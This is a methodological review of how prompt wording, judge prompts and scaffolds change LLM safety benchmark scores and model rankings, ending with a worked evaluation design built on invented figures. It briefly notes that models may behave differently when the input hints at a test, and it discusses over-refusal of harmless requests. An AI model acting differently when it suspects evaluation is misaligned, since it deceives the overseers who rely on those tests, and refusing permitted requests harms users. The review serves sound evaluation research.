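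Zhang ran a second experiment with three judges, in which the mean tau fell to 0.74, but each judge had different prompts. GLM-5 used all the third wordings and flagged 14.2% of responses, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet. GLM-5's high rate came from the wording. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet flagged 17.0% with GLM-5's prompts and 11.6% with MiniMax M2's, so both of the other judges were more lenient than Claude Sonnet when given the same prompts.

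Zhang excluded the 4.6% of Claude Sonnet's verdicts that the software could not read. Zhang reports in an appendix that excluding them barely affects the swings, but the appendix lists GLM-5's swing as 6.4 points, while the main results list it as 18.6. Zhang probably ran this check on the wrong data, because the largest and average swings in the appendix nearly match those of the three-judge experiment.

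### The part played by copyright

Copyright requests, which ask a model to reproduce protected text, make up 100 of the 400 items. Their average unsafe compliance rate varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts. No other category's rate varied by more than 5.4 points, and the rate for harassment stayed at zero.

The six-model average rises by 11.9 points from the lowest judge prompt to the highest. The 300 requests that don't involve copyright account for at most 2.7 of those points, so copyright requests contribute about four fifths of the rise. Without the copyright requests, the average would have moved by no more than about 3.5 points.

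Zhang attributes the swing to reasonable disagreement about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The definition of harm probably made this worse, because "specific, actionable information" suits instructions for a weapon better than song lyrics. Mazeika and colleagues avoided the problem by grading these items with software instead of a language model. The software compares the response with stored fingerprints of the protected text and counts it as harmful only if the text is there, so a HarmBench score from the original graders would not have this swing.

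The 24-point range for DeepSeek V3 is thus a poor guide to the effect of rewording on other safety tests. It better illustrates what happens when a judge prompt does not settle the hard cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that judges do worse on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit content such as violence. Zhang does not report rates by model within each category, so it is unclear whether GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet would still swap places without the copyright items.

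### Unstable verdicts and stable rankings

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested rewording on a wider range of tasks, none of them about safety, in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took published judge prompts for grading answers, conversations and summaries, had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase each four times, and ran the originals and paraphrases on five judges. People who compared the versions mostly agreed that all five described the same task.

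The verdicts changed a great deal. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 when a judge answered the same prompt five times. It averaged 0.40 across the paraphrases according to the paper's main table, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

In a separate experiment, one judge ranked four models under each of the five versions, with results averaged over three samples of 100 responses per task. The mean Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18 for answer correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, so about two or three of the six model pairs changed order between versions. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. Tau was 0.64 for summaries. For the MT-Bench judge prompt, which is used to score general quality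 from 1 to 10, it was 0.80 and 1.00 on two sets of conversations.

SQuAD correctness had the least stable ranking of any task but some of the most stable verdicts. It was one of only two settings where average agreement stayed above 0.61, a common minimum for human studies. Agreement under the MT-Bench prompts averaged 0.28, yet the rankings hardly changed.

A main effect can explain this. If a new judge prompt lowers every score by one point, every verdict changes but the ranking stays the same. On SQuAD, the four models may be so close that a few changed verdicts reorder them. Subasic and colleagues report the models' ranks but not their average scores, and they did not rerun the ranking with an unchanged prompt, so the 0.18 could come from an interaction, noise among near-equal models, or both.

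The flipped verdicts in other judge studies, like the flipped answers in *Brittlebench*, are not evidence that rankings change. After subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording lowered agreement by 3 to 6 points on three tasks and by 18 points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the rating scale and converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores matched the original scores no more closely than two identical runs matched each other.

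*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) is closer to Zhang's subject because it reworded safety rules. Moving the exceptions to the front of the rules, without changing their content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's normal variation. Correcting for that variation matters for GPT-5.4-mini, which flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts for each type of rewording but also 6.8% when nothing changed, so the effect of rewording was not statistically significant.

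### Which judge prompt is right

None of these comparisons can identify the best judge prompt. DeepSeek V3's true rate could be near 13%, near 37% or outside that range, and Zhang says the experiment has no human labels to check against. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge can be wrong about every item and still get a perfect stability score if it gives the same verdicts under both wordings.

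Stability can even be a sign of a bad judge, because a judge whose instructions have little effect on its verdicts will look robust to paraphrasing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion, so that a response that had met it should now fail. The judge correctly changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one model's responses and 32% for another's.

Different judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to HarmBench requests, most of them from jailbreak attempts. On some kinds of request, four safety judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Accuracy also depended on the tested model. For direct requests, HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B, on a sample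 where guessing would give 50%. These numbers exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the sample contains many harmless responses that look harmful.

Fiedler shows that errors shared by judges can reverse a ranking. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, according to the answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. An evaluator who used the second judge to check the first would have become more confident in the wrong ranking. Both judges were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3.

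With human labels for some of the responses, an evaluator can estimate sensitivity and specificity and correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Each model needs its own labels. When Fiedler used one pair of estimated error rates for both models, the correction made the biology result worse, and Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge. A different method with separate labels for each model got the order right but put the lead at 14.9 points, three times its true size. No correction can make the comparison reliable if the judge can barely distinguish right from wrong.

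Human labels can also show whether a judge prompt leads to more missed violations or more false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared judges' verdicts with human ones. One judge, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm under one judge prompt and 20 under another. Adding solved examples reduced the ratio to about five. The examples mostly changed the judge's threshold for reporting a violation, much as a safety instruction in a system prompt does.

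Human scores sometimes give little reason to prefer one wording over another. On the three datasets for which Subasic and colleagues had human scores, the original judge prompt's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best paraphrase's. Averaging the judge's scores over all five versions of the prompt gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single version. Averaging five runs of one prompt might have produced part of that gain, but the study did not test this.

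Human annotators also need a definition of harm before they can label responses. Schwinn and colleagues told theirs to count a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. Zhang's definition requires specific information that enables the harm. A confident but useless recipe for a poison is harmful by the first definition and arguably harmless by the second. Researchers can use the labels to find which judge prompt applies a definition most accurately, but they have to choose the definition first.

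Zhang proposes having people label the responses on which the judge prompts disagree. This would be a way to choose among the 12 prompts without much labeling, since they agree on most responses. It would not give DeepSeek V3's true rate, because it would miss every response that all 12 prompts got wrong. To estimate true rates, the annotators would also need to label a random sample of each model's undisputed responses.

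## Studies that divide the variance into shares

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing, such as the template or the judge prompt, and measured the effect. A few recent studies vary several things at once and report what percentage of the variation in scores comes from each. Their percentages for the prompt range from under 0.5% to 36%, in large part because they are percentages of different totals. Someone who ignored this could cite them to argue that wording hardly matters or that it matters almost as much as the choice of model.

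### A complete breakdown from repeated runs

The cleanest estimate comes from the plastic-bottle experiment described earlier, which did not test safety. Haase and colleagues ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model, enough to separate the model-by-prompt interaction from chance. A scoring program rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average over its ideas. The researchers also counted the ideas in each response. The table gives each source's share of the variance between single responses.

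| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model×prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the three published shares for the number of ideas.)

Both columns come from the same ten prompts, but the prompt's share is almost nine times as large for originality. This is because five of the prompts used a strategy meant to improve the ideas, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic answers, and none asked for more ideas. The interaction's share is nearly the same in both columns, so a small main effect of the prompt is poor evidence that the model-by-prompt interaction is small.

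These shares are enough for a D-study. With one prompt and 100 runs per model, the generalizability coefficient *G* for originality is 40.9/(40.9 + 12.1 + 10.6/100), or 0.77. With ten prompts and one run of each, it is 40.9/(40.9 + 12.1/10 + 10.6/10), or 0.95. So ten responses spread over ten prompts rank the models more reliably than 100 responses to a single prompt.

The published confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the shares. The interval for the originality interaction is 11.7% to 12.7%, but Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling the runs within each combination of model and prompt, so it doesn't account for how the share might change with different prompts. With only ten prompts, the true variance between prompts could plausibly be from half to three times the estimate.

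The ten prompts also mix different test conditions with near-equivalent wordings. In the terms used earlier, the five strategies are different test conditions, while a paraphrase, a change of order and a few typos are closer to equivalent wordings. The 12.1% combines both kinds, so the share for equivalent wordings alone could be much smaller.

### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

The largest breakdown for safety scores concerns scaffolds. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks. They cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals of harmful and harmless requests (XSTest and OR-Bench) and *sycophancy*, which here means choosing the answer that matches the user's stated views. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

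- *ReAct*: the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- *Multi-agent*: a second call to the same model criticises the answer, and the first call may revise it once.
- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts without seeing the whole question, and a final call combines the answers.

Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, which limits the room for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The study later added a sixth AI model and switched to a different statistical model, among other changes. It scored 60,112 answers as safe or unsafe and divided the variance as follows.

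| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model×benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold×benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model×scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The remainder is so large because the analysis has no term for individual questions. The remainder therefore includes every difference between answers to different questions on the same benchmark, along with chance and the three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark.

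Although the share is only 0.5%, it includes a substantial loss of safety with map-reduce. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Compared with answering directly, map-reduce added about one unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The 0.5% can be roughly reproduced by scoring a safe answer as 100 and an unsafe one as 0. When 73.7% of answers are safe, the variance of single answers is 73.7 × 26.3, or about 1,940. The four scaffold averages lie 2.3, 1.5, 1.4 and 5.1 points from their mean, and the average of these squared distances is 8.6. Dividing 8.6 by 1,940 gives 0.44%, close to the published 0.5%.

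With any yes-or-no score, the choice of prompt can change a model's average substantially and still explain little of the variance of single answers. If a model gave safe answers 40% of the time under one prompt and 60% under another, the choice of prompt would explain only 4% of that variance. Most of the variance arises because each answer must score either 0 or 100.

Averaging over benchmarks hides further changes. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias benchmark by 7.5 points and raised them on the misconceptions benchmark by 4.1, but it lowered the overall rate by only 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for calling two conditions equivalent.

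### How a 0.5% share can hide a 35.6-point change

Models differed most on the sycophancy benchmark. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because a different version of Gemini answered the questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
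| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which cut Opus's lead over Llama from 38.0 points to 2.4. Opus also went from 6.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 13.6 points behind, a change far too large to be due to chance on about 500 questions. Yet the average score of all five models moved by less than half a point.

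Using the formulas from the statistics section, these 20 rates give the interaction a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Its share can be calculated in at least three ways:

| Source | Variance of single answers | Variance of the 20 rates | Error when comparing two models under one scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.5% | 79% | none (this is what the test measures) |
| Scaffold | 0.03% | 0.5% | none (it cancels) |
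| Model×scaffold | 1.1% | 20% | about 90% |
| Items and chance | 94% | included above | about 10% |

The first column divides by the variance of single answers, which is about 2,260 on this benchmark. The second divides by the variance of rates, each averaged over about 500 questions. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between answers, so the total falls to 129 and every other share rises. The third column treats the scaffold as random and counts only the error variance that could mislead someone who compares two models under one scaffold and expects the result to hold under the others. Almost all of this error variance comes from the interaction.

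So the same interaction is 1.1%, 20% or about 90% of the variance. In the full study, the whole interaction in the table of rates, including the 35.6-point change, is about 0.2% of the variance of all 60,112 answers, because the sycophancy benchmark supplies only a sixth of them. Part of that 0.2% isn't in the 0.5% for model×scaffold, because the opposite changes in Opus and Llama are largely specific to one benchmark. They therefore belong to the three-way effect, which the published table leaves in the remainder.

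One possible cause is what the models wrote when they split the questions into sub-questions. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. When Opus mentioned them, 18.7% of its final answers resisted the user's view, compared with 46.0% when it did not. Llama's figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Splitting the question may have helped Llama by hiding the user's views from most of the calls. Gringras ran this analysis after seeing the results, and the questions where a model mentions the user's views may differ in other ways, so the analysis doesn't establish the cause.

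Map-reduce also changed the answer format, because most of the separate calls did not include the multiple-choice options. Gringras therefore put the options back into every call for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. The effect of this repair also varied by model. Opus regained 91% of what it had lost, GPT-5.2 regained 40%, and Llama regained nothing.

In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 higher for misconceptions and 19.6 higher for sycophancy, but 9.2 lower for general knowledge. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points in multiple-choice form and trailed by 15 in open-ended form. With only 70 of these questions, each score could easily be 6 points off. Software graded the multiple-choice answers and a judge graded the others, so some of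 the reversal may come from the difference in grading.

### What the low *G* means

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient, *G*, using the five models with complete data and treating both scaffolds and benchmarks as random. It is 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

The model×benchmark interaction makes up 58.8% of the variance in this analysis, compared with 1.9% in the table of single answers. This analysis uses averages, and it must also leave out the benchmarks' main effect, which would dwarf everything else because average scores without a scaffold range from 34% to 91% across the benchmarks.

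The published figures imply a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the models' general level of safety and 8 or 9 points for the model×benchmark interaction. A model that does well on bias may do badly on sycophancy, so an average of four such benchmarks is a poor guide to how the models would rank on other benchmarks. Gringras uses this as an argument against a single composite score, and it is a good one.

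This estimate of *G* does not show that the individual scores are unreliable or that prompts reorder models. Treating the four benchmarks as fixed, so that the ranking applied only to them, would give a *G* of roughly 0.9 on the same data. The estimate is also very unstable with so few models. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, and a different method that includes Gemini's available scores gives 0.37.

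### Shares of a final average

Messing divides the variance of a benchmark's final average instead. The safety example uses 141 responses from four models to requests from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Each of three judges graded every response eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 verdicts.

About 94% of the verdicts were "safe". The judge×response interaction was the largest source of variance in a single verdict, at 44%, which means the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 5%. For the final average, wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%.

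The wording×judge interaction matters more in the final average because averaging shrinks it less. Averaging divides the judge×response variance by 423, the number of response-judge combinations (141 × 3), but divides the wording×judge variance by only 15 (5 × 3). The wording×judge interaction therefore makes up only about 0.7% of the variance of a single verdict but 12.4% of the variance of the final average. Since the final average has a standard error of 1.4 points, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

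The 12.4% describes how differently the three judges react to new instructions, so it is not a model-by-prompt interaction in the sense used for rankings. The analysis doesn't separate the 141 responses by tested model, so it can't show whether new instructions would change the order of the four models. The judge-prompt table in the previous section is better evidence on that question because it keeps the tested models separate.

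Messing used the variance components to predict the precision of other designs. Three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. (If all the error shrank with the number of responses, nine times as many would reduce it by 67%.) The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the simplest design but would reduce the error by only another 3%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few judges and wordings.

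Prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, as mentioned earlier, but wording had little effect on two of the three models tested and a larger effect on the third.

Even a 2.7% share of the variance from wording can be worth reducing. In a simulation with 200 MMLU questions, Messing compared ways of allocating the same number of model calls. Using several wordings instead of one roughly halved the error. Messing measured error against the average over those same 200 questions, so a test that used all of them had no error from sampling questions, only from wording and random variation between runs. The 2.7% figure applies when the benchmark could have used different questions, and wording's share is much higher when the questions are fixed.

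### Intervals that get worse with more data

A source with a small share of the variance can also make confidence intervals misleading on a large benchmark. Messing simulated evaluations with known variance components, 1,000 times for each number of items, and calculated five kinds of 95% confidence interval. The simplest allowed only for variation between items, and each of the others allowed for additional sources. As in the Chatbot Arena simulation, the simplest interval contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

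How often the simple interval missed the true value depended on the task. With variance components from the safety example, it contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for an interval that included all the sources of variance. When judges rated the political ideology of texts on a five-point scale, the figures were 49% and 93%. If the errors are normally distributed, coverage of 49% means that the real standard error was about three times the calculated one.

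Intervals can also be too wide. In the MMLU simulation, the intervals that accounted for all the sources of variance contained the true value at least 98% of the time, so they were wider than a 95% interval needs to be.

### When "prompt" means the test item

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) sent 901 different requests on socially sensitive topics to 11 models, and three judges scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The prompt explained 25.8% of the variance and the model 13.9%. A "prompt" here is a test item, so the 25.8% means that some requests led to riskier responses than others across the models. Abhishek and colleagues did not test reworded versions of the same request, so these figures don't show whether wording matters more than the choice of model.

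Part of the 25.8% is also due to chance. Each request's average comes from only 11 responses, so the averages would differ somewhat even if all the requests were equally risky. If the shares are sums of squares, as is usual for this method, chance accounts for about 6 of the 25.8 percentage points.

The model-by-item interaction could be large, but it cannot be separated from chance because each model answered each request only once. Together, they make up the remaining 60.3% of the variance. Both average out almost completely over 901 requests, so these shares imply that the models would rank in nearly the same order by average risk on a new set of 901 similar requests (*G* is about 0.995). The study does not estimate how stable the ranking would be under a different template or judge prompt.

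### Small prompt shares in other studies

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, also report that prompts, here meaning instructions, account for small shares of the variance. They used several prompting techniques to have 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They then compared each rating with a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and divided the variance of the squared error into shares.

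The model accounts for 7% of this variance, the prompt for 2% and the model-by-prompt interaction for another 2%. The three-way interaction of model, prompt and transcript accounts for 14%. The three-way interaction averages out when models are compared across many lessons, but it would matter to a teacher who received a single rating.

The prompt's 2% share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. Hardy and Kim interpret the long upper tail as a sign that prompts are brittle and can occasionally add large errors. A simpler explanation is that the study used too few prompting techniques to estimate how much prompts vary in general.

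Studies also group changes of wording differently. Zhou and colleagues counted translations as surface forms, like paraphrases. *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of whether models recommend a brand, has separate variance components for paraphrase and language. Translation can affect different models very differently, so the "paraphrase" share could change considerably depending on whether it includes translations.

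### Comparing the percentages

The table lists what each study varied and which variance it divided.

| Study | What varied | Variance of what | Share of the main effect | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Direct use and three scaffolds | Single safe-or-unsafe answers | 0.5% | 0.5% with the model |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Ten prompts, half of them creative strategies | Average originality of one response | 36.4% | 12.1% with the model |
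| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | The same ten prompts | Number of ideas in one response | 4.2% | 10.8% with the model |
| Messing, AILuminate | Five wordings of the judge's instructions | Final average over 141 responses | Under 0.5% | 12.4% with the judge |
| Messing, MMLU | Wordings of the question template | Final average over questions | 2.7% for all prompt terms together | Included in the 2.7% |
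| Abhishek and colleagues | 901 test items | Risk score of one response | 25.8% | Not separated from chance |
| Hardy and Kim | Several prompting techniques | Squared error of one rating | 2% | 2% with the model |

The "about half" reported in *Brittlebench* would need a separate row because it is a share of the variance within a single model, so its denominator excludes differences between models.

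Even two studies with the same denominator can get different shares because they sampled different prompts. Messing used five paraphrases written by one language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Messing considers them more alike than wordings by different people would be, and so treats the prompt's share as a lower bound. The faulty MMLU prompt described earlier is an extreme example of one wording changing a share.

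The choice of judges also affects the shares. In a follow-up check of the AILuminate result, the judge×response interaction accounted for 24% of the variance with the original three judges, which included a smaller model, and 61% with three leading commercial models as judges.

Shares also depend on the scale. When Messing repeated the AILuminate analysis on the log-odds scale, the judge×response share rose from 44% to 87%. Messing warns against applying such shares to benchmarks with different average scores.

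A better comparison divides the interaction's variance by the variance between models. Both are shares of the same total, so the total cancels. For Haase and colleagues, the ratio is 0.29 for originality and 0.21 for the number of ideas. It is about 0.33 for the sycophancy scores in Gringras and 0.17 for the judge-prompt table in the previous section. Interactions with shares as different as 1.1% and 12.1% are therefore similar in size relative to the variance between models.

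The ratio also limits how reliable a single-prompt ranking can be. With one prompt and no other error, *G* is 1/(1 + ratio), which is between 0.75 and 0.85 in these four cases. For the sycophancy scores, "one prompt" means one scaffold. The four values may be similar partly by coincidence, since the tasks, models and changes have little in common, and several of the changes created different test conditions.

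All four cases also include models whose scores are far apart, which raises *G*. If the scores were half as far apart and the interaction stayed the same, *G* would be at most 0.43 to 0.59.

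## How to design and report an evaluation that allows for the interaction

An evaluator can allow for the interaction by testing every model with several equivalent prompt wordings and basing the error bars on how much the gaps between models vary across wordings. Official guidance only touches on this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark tests, in January 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a passage on how the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, even though format can cause "random or systematic variations" in scores.

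The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, rephrase the instructions and report how much performance changes. This would be an improvement, but a separate sensitivity figure for each model doesn't show whether the models' ranking changes. The evaluator has to compare the models under each wording to find that out.

The procedure is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a consumer group wants to publish which of three models, A, B and C, gives harmful help least often in ordinary use. (All the group's figures are invented.)

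### Stating the question and choosing the wordings

The group first has to decide whether to measure average behaviour, the worst case or the most that a determined user could extract. Its readers mostly don't tune their prompts, so it chooses average behaviour across ordinary wordings.

For the worst case, evaluators could report a high quantile of the unsafe compliance rate across wordings, such as the rate that only one wording in 20 exceeds. They would also have to state how many wordings they tried.

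An evaluator trying to find the most that a user could extract would tune a prompt for each model. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) suggests splitting the items into three separate sets, with two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 1,000 requests, that leaves 200 to 300 for the final score, so a rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. NAAIMES adds that an evaluator with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning. It allows prompts to differ between models when they are tuned this way, but says the grading should be the same for all of them.

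Next, before seeing any scores, the group writes down which prompts are eligible. It accepts system prompts of one to three English sentences that tell the model it is a general assistant and ask for clear, useful answers. It excludes personas, safety instructions and orders to answer everything, because these change the task.

Three people and two language models each write five candidate wordings. Using several writers matters because paraphrases from one language model tend to resemble each other. Two reviewers then check that every candidate gives the model being evaluated the same role, information, options and priorities. They reject one candidate from each writer, leaving 20. One of the rejected wordings says never to turn a user away, and another mentions a test. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation.

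From here on, the group may drop a wording only for a fault, such as cutting off responses, and not because of its scores. The group also reads some responses from every combination of model and wording to check that the grading works, because Hua and colleagues found that rigid answer extraction can make models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

### Running a pilot

The pilot uses six of the 20 wordings, drawn at random, and 100 requests. Each model gets each request twice under each wording, for a total of 3,600 responses. The table gives the unsafe compliance rates in percent.

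| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Wording 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Model B | 5 | 13 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Model C | 16 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Average | 10 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The group would have put A 7 points ahead of B if it had used only wording 2, and B 4 points ahead of A if it had used only wording 1. C has the highest rate under all six wordings.

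To estimate the interaction, the group calculates the residual in each cell. For A under wording 1, it is 9 − (8 + 10 − 12) = +3 points. The 18 squared residuals add up to 72, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10 gives a variance of 7.2.

Some of that is noise. The group uses the item-level results to estimate a standard deviation of 16 points for repeated runs and 12 for the three-way effect of model, wording and request. With 100 requests and two runs of each, these add 12²/100 + 16²/200, or about 2.7, to the observed variance. Subtracting this leaves a variance of about 4.5 for the interaction itself, or a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

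Six wordings give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.4 points. But the pilot rules out designs that would work only if the interaction were negligible.

Pilots with too little data are often inconclusive. *In other words*, a LessWrong post about a five-day project to reword alignment evaluations, reports inconsistent results for almost every evaluation, model and type of rewording. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scores for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. The differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions, and reruns of the same setup varied by about as much. Such a result is compatible with the prompt having no effect or changing the score by several percentage points.

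### Choosing the numbers of wordings and requests

The group wants to distinguish two models whose true rates differ by 3 points, so the standard error of the difference must be at most about 1.4 points. The main test has 1,000 requests. The pilot also gave a standard deviation of 15 points for the model×item term, and the group puts all these estimates into the formula for the variance of a difference. The last two columns give the standard error if the interaction is 2.1 points, as estimated, or 4.4 points, the top of the interval.

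| Wordings | Use of the 1,000 requests | Responses per model | Standard error, 2.1 | Standard error, 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each request once | 1,000 | 3.20 | 6.34 |
| 1 | Each request four times | 4,000 | 3.13 | 6.31 |
| 20 | Each request under one wording | 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.79 |
| 20 | Each request under four wordings | 4,000 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| 20 | Each request under all 20 | 20,000 | 0.97 | 1.56 |

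Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between testing more tasks and repeating the same ones. A third option is to use more wordings, which is by far the best choice here. Running each request four times under one wording barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the requests over 20 wordings more than halves it without requiring more responses.

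The group chooses to send each request under four wordings, with the same allocation for all three models. Using one wording per request would rank the models almost as well, but with only 50 requests per wording it would estimate the interaction very poorly, with an interval from zero to about 4 points. Using all 20 wordings for each request would require five times as many prompts as the chosen design and be hardly more precise.

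### What to publish

The group publishes enough for readers to check the comparison and apply it to their own prompts:

- *The exact prompts*, including those the reviewers rejected and why.
- *The model-by-prompt table*, with the number of requests and runs in each cell.
- *The standard deviation of the interaction*, with an interval.
- *An interval for each difference between two models* that allows for wordings as well as requests. Intervals for the separate scores are not enough.
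- *How often each pair changes order*, both as a count and after correcting for noise.
- *The scoring rule*, meaning the definition of harm, the judge, the judge prompt, and what happens to responses the software can't read.

NAAIMES also wants evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings, and to keep full logs of both the model and the judge. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, say that most evaluation reports give scores without a measure of uncertainty. They also criticise developers' safety frameworks, with Anthropic's as their example, for defining danger thresholds as single values. If the threshold is 25% and the error is several points, a score of 24.9% should not count as safe while 25.1% counts as dangerous.

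The group's results paragraph could read:

> Averaged over 20 equivalent system prompts, model A gave usable harmful content for 7.6% of harmful requests, model B for 10.8% and model C for 18.1%. A's rate was 3.2 points lower than B's (95% interval 1.0 to 5.4) and 10.5 points lower than C's (8.3 to 12.7). B's rate was 7.3 points lower than C's (5.1 to 9.5). The model-by-prompt interaction had a standard deviation of 2.1 points (1.4 to 3.1). B had a lower rate than A under 4 of the 20 prompts, and C had a lower rate than B under one. After correction for noise, B would have a lower rate than A under about 14% of new prompts of the same kind. A's refusal rate on harmless requests was 2.8 points higher than B's (0.6 to 5.0). Replacing the single judge prompt used for grading with either of two others changed the gap between A and B by at most 0.9 points. These results apply to short English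 system prompts without safety instructions.

The count of 4 in 20 is higher than 14% because each cell has only 200 requests, so noise alone reverses some close pairs. The 14% comes from comparing the 3.2-point gap with its standard deviation across wordings, √2 × 2.1, or about 3.0 points. The 14% is rough, because the chance of a reversal would be 3% if the true gap were at the top of its interval and 37% if it were at the bottom.

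The paragraph includes over-refusal because a lower unsafe compliance rate often comes with more over-refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight safety benchmarks and found that models which did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests, with a correlation of about −0.7.

### Statistical tools

The group sent each request under only four of the 20 wordings, so simple averages are not the best way to analyse the results. A *generalized linear mixed model* handles such gaps. It predicts the log-odds of a harmful response as a sum:

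log-odds = model + wording + request + model×wording + model×request.

The analyst then converts the fitted values back to percentages.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) recommends this kind of analysis. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include the uncertainty from choosing the questions.

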